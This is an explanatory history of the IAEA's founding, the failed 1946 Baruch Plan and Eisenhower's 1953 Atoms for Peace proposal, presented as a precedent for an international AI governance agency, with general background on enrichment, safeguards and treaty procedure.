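# The founding of the IAEA and Atoms for Peace as a precedent for an international AI agency

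## What the IAEA is and why its founding matters to AI policy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, and its founding treaty, the Statute, came into force on 29 July 1957. According to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*, the agency has about 2,500 employees and, as of December 2025, 181 member states. Since 2023, company heads, UN officials and researchers have cited it as a model for an international AI agency.

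### Why the same material can feed a reactor or a bomb

A power reactor and an atomic bomb use the same reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If, on average, exactly one of those neutrons causes another split, the reaction holds steady and gives off heat, which a power station turns into electricity. If the average is two, as in a bomb, the number of splits doubles at each step. Each step takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the 80 or so doublings needed to split roughly a kilogram of uranium take less than a millionth of a second.

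Few kinds of atom can sustain such a reaction. Uranium-235 is the only one found in nature in any quantity, and it makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Fuel at that level cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Weapons-grade uranium, by comparison, is enriched to about 90%.

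Enriching uranium from 4.5%, the level used in reactor fuel, to 90%, which is weapons grade, takes less work than the percentages suggest. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4.5%, a plant has to remove about 844 of the other atoms. Removing another 144 brings the mixture to 60%, and 4 more bring it to 90%. (This ignores the uranium-235 that a real plant loses on the way.) So a country that can make its own reactor fuel has already learned to do most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. This also explains the alarm over Iran's stockpile of 440.9 kilograms at 60%. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) calls that level "a short, technical step" from weapons grade.

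Plutonium is a second route. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction, so every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium. To use that plutonium in new fuel or weapons, a state has to dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing. The Statute covers the materials from both routes with one term, "special fissionable material", which includes plutonium-239, uranium-233 and any uranium enriched above its natural level. It has no separate category for weapons-grade material.

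Both routes need heavy industry. The two forms of uranium are chemically alike and differ in weight by little more than 1%, so each pass through a separating machine achieves very little, and an enrichment plant needs hundreds or thousands of machines to repeat the step. One plant that the United States built for its wartime bomb project, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, filled a U-shaped building half a mile long. Reactors need massive shielding and cooling, and reprocessing plants handle fuel so radioactive that operators must use remote controls. These sites are expensive, and there are few enough of them that inspectors can keep a list.

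The list can still have gaps, because modern centrifuge plants are far smaller than the wartime enrichment plants and can be built underground. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies written for AI policy, recounts the episode.

### What the agency does

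Safeguards are the accounting, reporting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A state records its uranium and plutonium and reports the totals. Inspectors then visit to count and measure the material and compare their results with the state's reports. They are looking for diversion, the movement of material or equipment from a declared peaceful use to a military one. The IAEA reported that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 on-site checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

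Under its Statute alone, the IAEA may apply safeguards only to its own projects and where states request them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, the nuclear policy analyst Mark Hibbs (2017) traces much of the agency's character to this difference. States must follow safeguards agreements to the letter, and this legal obligation has made members more willing to pay for the work. The agency has no such treaty behind its work in other fields and depends more there on what its members will tolerate.

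Nuclear safety is the clearest case. The agency writes safety standards, and from the 1960s its staff tried to make them binding, but the member states on its Board never agreed. During the 1970s it dropped the idea of inspecting plants for compliance. Its influence grew after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, when governments concluded new safety conventions, but they did not give it power to make rules or verify compliance. It relies instead on its expertise and a certain standing with all sides. It runs an emergency centre in Vienna around the clock. In 2026 it secured a seventh local truce around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine so that crews could repair the power supply, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026).

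The third field is technical assistance, which includes training cancer doctors, helping governments plan for nuclear power, and passing on equipment and know-how. It gets less attention abroad than inspection, yet Hibbs calls it the main reason the great majority of members belong. In 2017 the agency spent about €135 million on safeguards, and its assistance fund stood at about €90 million. Not long after the NPT came into force, states with advanced nuclear technology and states without it agreed that the two budgets should grow together. Some participants thought the bargain cynical, but it has lasted.

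### Who decides, and what happens when a state cheats

All member states sit in the General Conference, which meets every September and gives each of them one vote. It approves the budget and admits new members. The 35-member Board of Governors meets five times a year and makes most decisions. Thirteen of its seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, which the outgoing Board chooses under Article VI of the IAEA Statute. It picks the ten most advanced members in the world, then adds the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms. This arrangement keeps the nuclear powers on the Board without giving any of them a veto, because the Board decides most questions by a simple majority and the budget by a two-thirds majority.

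The Board appoints a Director General to head the staff for a four-year term, with the Conference's approval. Neither the Director General nor the inspectors may take instructions from any government.

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend a state's membership rights, but these measures hurt only a government that values what the agency provides. Apart from these measures, Wasil and colleagues are right that the agency cannot take action itself and only supplies information to those who can. Trade sanctions, asset freezes and force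 are matters for the Security Council, where five states hold a veto.

Iran's case has tested this procedure twice. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and, after Iran failed to comply, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. This time Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) rates action by the Council as unlikely because both can block it. The agency used the same power both times, but the great powers' willingness to act on its report had changed. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed Iranian sites since Israel and the United States struck them in June 2025.

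### How a treaty body comes to exist

An organisation like the IAEA rests on a treaty, and a treaty passes through several steps that are easy to run together.

A treaty like the IAEA Statute begins with a *proposal*, such as Eisenhower's speech, which binds nobody. Negotiators then *draft* the articles. For the IAEA, a group of twelve nations, including the United States and the Soviet Union, prepared the text and took it to a conference at UN headquarters in New York, where, by the IAEA's account, 81 nations approved it unanimously. The approval came on 23 October 1956, and the Statute opened for *signature* three days later.

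A signature expresses a government's intention to join a treaty, but the state becomes a party only after *ratification*, its formal consent under its own constitution. In the United States, this requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Each government then deposits a document of ratification with the state that looks after the treaty, which for the IAEA's Statute is the United States.

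A treaty *enters into force* when it becomes law for the states that have ratified it, and its drafters decide in advance what will trigger this. The Statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the agency could not start with only states that lacked nuclear industries. The condition was met on 29 July 1957, when Eisenhower ratified for the United States and Britain deposited its ratification. A Preparatory Commission had been working on a budget, a staff plan and a site for the headquarters since the first day of signature, so the first General Conference could meet in Vienna that October.

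Approving an amendment doesn't guarantee that it will take effect, because two thirds of all members must also accept it. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a history of the Board's composition, describes one amendment whose negotiation ended in 1999 and which is still not in force as of 2026.

### The main dates

| Date | Event | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki | – |
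| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which fails | 10 months |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb | 4 years |
| December 1953 | Eisenhower proposes an international atomic energy agency | 8 years 4 months |
| October 1956 | A conference in New York approves the Statute and opens it for signature | 11 years 2 months |
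| July 1957 | The Statute enters into force | 11 years 11 months |
| July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature | 22 years 10 months |
| March 1970 | The NPT enters into force | 24 years 6 months |

The Atoms for Peace speech came eight years and four months after Hiroshima. The IAEA's statute entered into force only three years and seven months later, just under twelve years after Hiroshima. The NPT, which gave the agency most of the inspection work it is now known for, came into force twelve and a half years after the statute.

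### Why people planning an AI agency study this history

Proponents of an international AI agency usually mean an intergovernmental body for advanced AI with member states, a staff and some power to set standards or check compliance. The IAEA appeals to them partly because AI, like fission, has civilian and military uses that are hard to separate, and partly because the United States and the Soviet Union helped found it together despite their rivalry. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* describes the drafting of the Statute, in a tense phase of the Cold War, as "a remarkable act of cooperation" between the two, which makes it worth studying for anyone who hopes for an agreement between the United States and China. The agency's modest start is also encouraging. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that its first safeguards rules applied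 only to research reactors and small power reactors, and expanded from there. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects sceptics' objections, including that governments share no view of AI's dangers comparable to their united response to Hiroshima.

The dates fit that last contrast poorly, because the shock of 1945 was not enough to make the plan of 1946 succeed. By the time governments agreed, the Soviet Union had its own bomb, the United States had given up on full international control and proposed something smaller, and many countries had come to want reactors. Some of these developments may have made agreement possible, while others merely came first. The value of the precedent depends on identifying which ones mattered, since an AI agency would need some counterpart to those but not to the rest.

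## The Baruch Plan of 1946: the first attempt at international control

The Baruch Plan was the American proposal of June 1946 to place atomic energy everywhere under an international authority. It grew out of an agreement among the wartime allies. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy once there were safeguards against military use. In Moscow that December, the Soviet Union agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission to work out the terms. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes the Moscow text as a trade. The Americans wanted the commission to proceed by stages so that they would not have to give away secrets early. The Soviets wanted it to answer to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The text included both provisions, and the two sides then spent much of the negotiation arguing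 over stages and the veto.

### Ownership instead of inspection

Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. Acheson's committee gave the technical work to a small board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, taught the other consultants how a bomb worked and led the drafting. The State Department released the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report in late March 1946.

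The consultants thought a weapons ban enforced by inspectors would fail if each country ran its own plants. The same mines, refineries and reactors can serve a power programme or a weapons programme, so finding a working plant would tell an inspector little about its owner's intentions. To catch diversion, inspectors would have to watch every stage from the ore to the finished fuel, and the consultants expected Americans, like anyone else, to find so many foreign inspectors obnoxious. Good scientists would not want to do police work, so the inspectors would fall behind the people they were inspecting in technical knowledge. Worst of all, every country would own plants that it could turn to weapons in a crisis and would suspect its rivals of planning to do so, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

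The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own and run everything dangerous, including the uranium and thorium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. A government that mined uranium itself would be breaking the treaty whatever its stated purpose, so nobody would have to judge its intentions. The Authority would also do research, even on weapons, which would attract able staff and keep them up to date on new ways to cheat. The staff would still have to look for secret sites, but the consultants believed that a whole programme, from mine to bomb, was too big to hide.

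Countries could keep "safe" activities, such as research reactors and power stations, under licence from the Authority. This depended on "denaturing" the fuel, which meant mixing it with another isotope (a form of the same element with a different weight) so that it would still run a reactor but would not readily explode. Other scientists attacked the idea within weeks, and Wu notes that 25 years later nobody had shown it to work in practice. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 makes it useless for a bomb, but a state with an enrichment plant can reverse this, and nobody has found a comparably practical way to denature plutonium.

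The Authority would have no bombs to enforce the rules, but its system would give members time to respond to a violation. It would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one state seized the plants on its soil, the others would have plants to fall back on. The consultants estimated that the offender would then need about a year to make enough weapons to pose a serious threat. One member of the group imagined a dictator of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff. In his scenario, the other members would go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first. Lilienthal granted that the plan was only a warning device, and argued that absolute security was unattainable.

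### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the UN, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. On the advice of men from the mining industry, he replaced international ownership of mines with "dominion", a loose term under which national and private companies could keep mining, regulated by the Authority.

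Baruch's larger change was to propose "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto it. He thought a warning of three months to a year was far too short for a debate in the Council. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the change. Some of the military chiefs Baruch consulted, including General Dwight Eisenhower, doubted that sanctions would work or that other countries would accept them, but Truman approved the sanctions anyway.

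On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission's first meeting that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). He proposed that, during the talks, the United States release only the information that delegates needed to understand the subject. After ratification, the Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. It would then take over plants in stages, receiving the relevant know-how as it did so. The United States would give up its weapons last. Baruch promised that bomb-making would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of once the system worked, but neither his speech nor the three American memoranda that followed specified the stage at which this would happen.

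### The Soviet reply and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the reverse order. States would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. A committee would then study how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The three schemes compare as follows.

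| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | The Authority owns and runs them | Companies and states mine under the Authority's regulation | States keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | States keep them; controls to follow |
| Response to a violation | Members receive a warning and decide for themselves | Punishment through the Security Council, with no veto | Punishment under national law; the veto stays |
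| American bombs | Given up at a later stage, not specified | Given up last, once safeguards work | Destroyed within three months |

In July, Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in part. The delegates turned to a committee of their scientists, which reported in October that it had found nothing in the available facts to suggest that effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet scientist on the committee called those facts limited and incomplete, which was fair, since most of them came from American publications.

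At the end of December 1946, the commission adopted a report based largely on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The margin mattered little because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Wu suggests that the majority may partly reflect the influence of the United States at the time. Most of the ten were also unlikely to build a bomb soon, so they had little to give up.

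Baruch resigned after the vote, but the talks continued for almost three more years. The Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, which the majority rejected, and in September 1947 it voted against the commission's second report. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and with India and Pakistan, never took up that report. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted that it was deadlocked, and the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6 but insisted on further talks, which it agreed to suspend in November 1949. The commission formally existed until 1952, according to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

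### Why it failed

The two governments argued most about the order of steps, and each had reason to fear the other's version. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its atomic weapons before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Under Baruch's, Soviet officials would have shown foreigners where their uranium and plants were, and therefore where to bomb, while American factories went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, put the Soviet case in July 1946. He argued that Moscow had only two things to bargain with, information about its uranium deposits and about the state of its research, and that Washington was asking for both before deciding whether to make a deal.

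The risks were also unequal if the process broke down halfway. The Soviet Union could not have made its sites secret again, while the United States would have kept its experience and most of its plants, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report assured American readers. A better schedule might have made the risks more equal, but the delegates never drafted one. In 1947 they could not agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant, because the Americans wanted to settle who would control the leftover nuclear fuel and the Soviet delegate would not separate that question from getting rid of the weapons.

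The veto drew more attention than it deserved. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that it would hardly matter in the case Baruch feared. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was war, and the other members could go to war without the Council's permission. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body take some decisions by majority vote, "in appropriate cases". Wu blames Baruch's rigidity for the failure to explore this offer, although Baruch had already resigned by then. The United States was not ready to accept Baruch's rule in general either. In 1948 the Senate's foreign relations committee wrote that no great power would let others send its troops into action without its consent. Dropping the veto clause would still have left international ownership in the plan, which Gromyko called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

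Soviet determination to have a bomb is a stronger explanation. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), an Oxford study written to draw lessons for AI, reports that Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945 and opposed any foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, but he was speaking in hindsight, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Wu mentions another possibility, that Stalin might have admitted inspectors in return for a free hand in Eastern Europe, but adds that nobody can prove or disprove it. The Soviet programme, however, never paused during the talks and produced a bomb before they ended.

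American seriousness is harder to judge, because it varied by person and by month. The consultants believed in their plan. Truman was interested at first, but in July 1946 he wrote to Baruch that the country must not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. The same month, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. By then, Zaidi and Dafoe find, the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda, as was Moscow. The United States also had a military reason for reluctance, since its army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946 while the Soviet Union kept large forces in Europe. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought that by January 1947 a Soviet "yes" would have left the United States "naked". It is therefore quite possible that Washington would have backed away from its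 own plan if Moscow had accepted it.

Espionage and secrecy made all this worse, though they probably didn't decide the outcome. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, a month before the Acheson-Lilienthal report came out, and turned many Americans against sharing anything. Historians disagree about how far it changed policy towards Moscow. Secrecy did more damage to American judgement. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run wartime science for the government, expected a Soviet bomb within three or four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, predicted twenty years, and he could dismiss critics because he was thought to know things they did not. His optimism rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Officials who believed him saw little risk in holding out for their own terms.

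Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several of these causes would have been enough alone, and the evidence supports this view. The veto seems the least important cause. The order of steps mattered, but mostly because it forced the two governments to show that Stalin would not forgo a bomb and that Truman would not give up American bombs first.

### The lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw

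The most hopeful lesson Zaidi and Dafoe draw is that when a new technology is frightening, people may seriously consider ideas that would normally sound naive. The history supports this well. A board of consultants proposed that a UN body own or manage every dangerous nuclear plant in the world, and about three months later the idea was official American policy. But considering an idea takes little commitment, and Zaidi and Dafoe themselves stress that much of the support was shallow. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required real concessions. Even Oppenheimer had changed his mind by 1947, when he urged Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

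They also conclude that secrecy harms decisions as well as trust. The best evidence comes from inside the American government, where military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities in January 1946 that called for 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. So the monopoly American negotiators relied on was much weaker than most of them knew.

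The record gives less support to Zaidi and Dafoe's advice that technical experts should have a central role in drafting proposals. Bush and Conant were right about the Soviet timetable, but the consultants were wrong to rely on denaturing, and they barely considered whether Moscow could accept the plan. Wu, writing half a century before Zaidi and Dafoe, listed excessive reliance on a technical design among the reasons the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe do say that experts need political skill, but the case suggests that someone involved in the drafting should have been responsible for asking what the Soviet Union would agree to.

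The most widely applicable lesson is that transparency can conflict with security, because inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow. That seems right for searches for hidden plants, but it is less clear for declared plants, where the Soviet Union was willing to accept periodic inspections by 1947. The majority dismissed the offer as inadequate. It was inadequate for complete disarmament, but a less ambitious agreement could have made use of it.

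Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that all of this comes from one case. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan. They think it could have succeeded only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been militarily equal. Some writers on AI think equality matters most. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will reject any AI agreement that does the same.

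### What had changed by 1953

In August 1946, less than two months after Baruch's speech, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. It put the American programme under a civilian commission and barred any exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A treaty on international control would have overridden the ban. Without one, the ban applied even to Britain, although Roosevelt had secretly promised it full postwar collaboration.

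The law could not preserve the monopoly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, as Bush and Conant had expected. Britain tested one in October 1952. A month later the United States exploded a thermonuclear device, in which a fission bomb sets off the fusion of hydrogen. It released roughly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device in August 1953.

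These events removed the basis for the bargain at the centre of the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if all other countries agreed never to build them. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had them too, and the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies who would have had to disarm together. American officials could no longer bargain with their atomic secrets, since the Soviet Union had learned what it needed through its own work and from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project. Prospectors had also begun to find uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946, which made a monopoly on the ore less plausible.

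Verification had become harder as well. The consultants had counted on a year's warning because a cheat would be starting with no bombs. Once states have stockpiles, a cheat can hide some of its bombs, so inspectors have to work out how much material each country has made. If a country has made enough for 1,000 bombs and inspectors can estimate its output to within 2%, the margin of error is 20 bombs. For the American stockpile of about seven bombs in 1946, the same margin would have been a fraction of one bomb. That stockpile passed 100 in 1949 and 10,000 by 1959. With thermonuclear weapons, even a few hidden bombs could decide a war.

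Any new proposal therefore had to leave most existing weapons in place, as Eisenhower's narrower one did in December 1953. If it involved sharing peaceful technology, Congress would first have to change the McMahon Act.

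## Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953

Eisenhower's proposal to the United Nations on 8 December 1953 grew out of a plan to tell Americans how dangerous the arms race had become. Eisenhower himself came up with the idea of an international agency late in the planning.

### From Operation Candor to a proposal

In November 1952, a week after Eisenhower's election, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme, met him at a golf club in Georgia and handed him a top secret memorandum. It reported that the first full-scale thermonuclear test had destroyed a Pacific island and left an underwater crater about 1,500 yards wide. Hewlett and Holl's official history, *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, records that Eisenhower saw no need "for us to build enough destructive power to destroy everything."

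In February 1953 he read a report that put this worry in political terms. The previous April, Dean Acheson, then Secretary of State, had asked a panel of consultants to rethink American strategy in the stalled UN disarmament talks. Oppenheimer chaired the panel and Vannevar Bush sat on it. Both had worked on the same problem in 1946, but they no longer expected an agreement. They thought that no major power would run short of fissile material for long, and that within five or ten years the Soviet Union would have enough weapons to destroy American society, even if the United States always had more.

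The panel's first recommendation was "candor", by which it meant that the government should tell the public how many weapons there were and how fast the number was growing. The consultants thought Americans were complacent. They also advised Washington to leave the UN disarmament talks and find better ways of communicating with Moscow. Eisenhower liked the report, but his Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, objected that the facts would frighten people. Eisenhower was torn because he also valued secrecy as a way to keep the Russians off balance.

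Eisenhower asked C. D. Jackson to draft a speech. Jackson was a magazine editor who had joined Eisenhower's campaign as a speechwriter and now advised him on political persuasion. He took up "Operation Candor" with enthusiasm and asked friends in advertising how to sell it. In June, Jackson sent Eisenhower a State Department draft, which Eisenhower rejected.

Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that summer, distrusted Oppenheimer and disliked releasing any information about weapons, but he could not openly oppose a president who had told reporters in July that the public needed to know more. According to Hewlett and Holl, he worked behind the scenes and probably helped a journalist write an article against Oppenheimer's case for openness. In August he told Jackson that he did not mind a presidential speech on the subject, as long as it contained no "comparative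 arithmetic" on the American and Soviet stockpiles.

The Soviet thermonuclear test that month made a speech more urgent and harder to write. To be honest about the danger, Eisenhower would now have to tell Americans that the Soviets had the hydrogen bomb too, and he had nothing to suggest they do about it. In early September John Foster Dulles, the new Secretary of State, suggested a spectacular effort to relax tensions with Moscow. Eisenhower worried that an endless arms race would ruin the country or push it into war.

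Within days Eisenhower had an idea of his own, which Robert Cutler, his national security adviser, passed to Strauss in a memorandum of 10 September. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give the United Nations the same amount of fissile material for peaceful use. Eisenhower suggested an amount that the United States could easily spare and the Soviet Union would find hard to match. Strauss replied a week later in a memorandum that the Eisenhower Library lists among the founding papers of Atoms for Peace, under the subject "nuclear sharing".

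Jackson and Strauss worked on the speech through the autumn. The idea suited Strauss better than Candor had, because a government can give away some uranium without revealing how much it has left. Over successive drafts, the emphasis moved from fear to hope. It also moved "steadily away from the American-Soviet rivalry" towards a contest between humanity and its weapons, according to the historian Ira Chernus, whom the IAEA quotes in its own account. Eisenhower was meeting the British and French leaders in Bermuda when the UN's invitation reached him, and he flew to New York from there. The day before the speech, the American ambassador in Moscow told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that it was coming.

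### What Eisenhower proposed

The first part of the speech was what remained of Candor. Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions since 1945, and that its stockpile had many times the explosive power of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. In May he had ordered officials to say only "atomic weapons" in public and never to mention thermonuclear ones, but now he spoke of hydrogen weapons equal to millions of tons of TNT. He withheld stockpile figures for both sides, as Strauss had wanted.

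Eisenhower concluded that knowledge of how to make the bomb would spread to other countries, "possibly all others", and that even a large lead in weapons could not protect a country from terrible damage in a surprise attack. Both are reasons not to rely on superiority, and Baruch could not easily have given them in 1946.

The proposal itself takes up only a few paragraphs in the IAEA's text of the speech. It has three steps.

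1. The governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, would start giving uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency under the UN, and would keep giving. Each would contribute only as much as "elementary prudence" allowed.
2. The agency would store and guard the material. Eisenhower called this store a "bank" and promised that scientists could make it practically immune to surprise seizure.
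3. The agency would find ways to allocate the material for peaceful use. Its experts would apply atomic energy to farming and medicine, and a special purpose would be to supply electricity to parts of the world that were short of it.

Eisenhower considered the third step the most important. It was also the furthest from being achieved, since no country yet had a commercial nuclear power station. He told the delegates that the capability to generate nuclear power was "already proved" and that scientists mostly needed enough material to work with.

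He also set four objectives for any plan he would submit to Congress. The plan should encourage worldwide research into peaceful uses, with enough material for every suitable experiment. It should "begin to diminish the potential destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles". It should show all peoples that the great powers cared more about human aspirations than armaments, and it should open a new channel for discussing the other problems between East and West.

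The objectives required very different contributions. Research needed only modest amounts of material, and an agency could have supported it without any Soviet contribution. The third and fourth objectives depended on Soviet participation, but a token gift would have been enough. Only the second required the two governments to give up enough material to affect their weapons, and Eisenhower had just said that the first contributions would be small. He left the size and ratio of the gifts to private talks.

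Those talks were a separate proposal. The General Assembly had recently suggested that the powers most concerned seek a disarmament agreement in private, and Eisenhower accepted at once. In his 29 December letter to Eisenhower, *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*, Jackson complained that the American press had completely overlooked this offer. He explained that the pool of material was partly "a device to give reality and substance" to the offer of talks.

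### A small start without world inspection

Eisenhower openly explained that he had chosen such a limited plan because it had "the great virtue" that governments could begin it without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection and control. In 1946 he had been among those who doubted Baruch's sanctions.

The design of the bank avoids the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan. The bank's staff would only have to weigh and test the material delivered to them, so they would not need to search for hidden plants or know how much a depositor had kept, or where. Neither side would have to show its mines or plants to foreigners or trust the other's declarations. If one government stopped contributing, the other could stop too, and would lose only the material it had already handed over. Because both could contribute in small equal steps, the old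 quarrel over which side should move first would hardly arise.

Later that month, Robert Bowie, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, outlined a full system of control in *Atomic Control Plan* (1953). It would have to cover the production of atomic material from the mine onwards, its storage, and its military and peaceful uses, with safeguards against secret production outside the known plants. Eisenhower's bank, by contrast, covered only the storage of material that governments chose to deposit.

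American planners had already considered a more drastic way of removing fissile material. NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper that set out Truman's Cold War strategy, argued that eliminating existing stocks and limiting future production might indefinitely postpone the date of a possible Soviet nuclear attack. According to the lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), the drafters saw that such a plan would in effect require destroying every plant that could make large amounts of fissile material, and that peaceful uses needing large amounts would have to wait. Eisenhower kept the idea of taking material out of the stockpiles but left the plants running, and he made peaceful use the main attraction.

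By avoiding inspection, Eisenhower left a gap in his proposal. He described how the agency would protect material in its vaults, but not how it would protect that material after lending it out. A country could divert the uranium it received for a reactor, or the plutonium made from it, to weapons. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), a confidential background paper, acknowledges that the president "did not explicitly refer to the problem of safeguards". It argues that the need for them was "at least implicit", because the purpose was to move material from military to peaceful uses and somebody would have to stop it from being moved back.

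That is a fair reading of the logic, but it was written three years later, after negotiators had spent months on safeguards. In 1953, leaving out inspection made the offer easier to accept. The rivals who had refused to inspect each other could begin without settling that question, and countries that hoped for reactors heard nothing about inspectors. People now cite the IAEA as a model for AI because of its inspections, which were not part of the speech that led to the agency.

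### The arithmetic of the uranium bank

Under Eisenhower's September idea of equal gifts, the side with the smaller stockpile would give up a larger share of it. Suppose the United States has enough fissile material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union has enough for 100, which is close to the ratio in later estimates for the end of 1953. The table shows the effect of different contributions, measured by the number of bombs the material could make.

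| Contribution | United States keeps | Soviet Union keeps | Ratio | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 | 900 |
| 50 each | 950 | 50 | 19 to 1 | 900 |
| 150 American, 50 Soviet | 850 | 50 | 17 to 1 | 800 |
| 10% each | 900 | 90 | 10 to 1 | 810 |
| 50% each | 500 | 50 | 10 to 1 | 450 |

If each side gives 50 bombs' worth of material, the Soviet Union loses half of its stockpile and the United States loses a twentieth. In general, if the larger stockpile is *a*, the smaller is *b* and each side gives *x*, the ratio rises from *a*/*b* to (*a* − *x*)/(*b* − *x*). The United States could even look generous, because with ten times as much material, it could give up to ten times as much as the Soviet Union without worsening its relative position.

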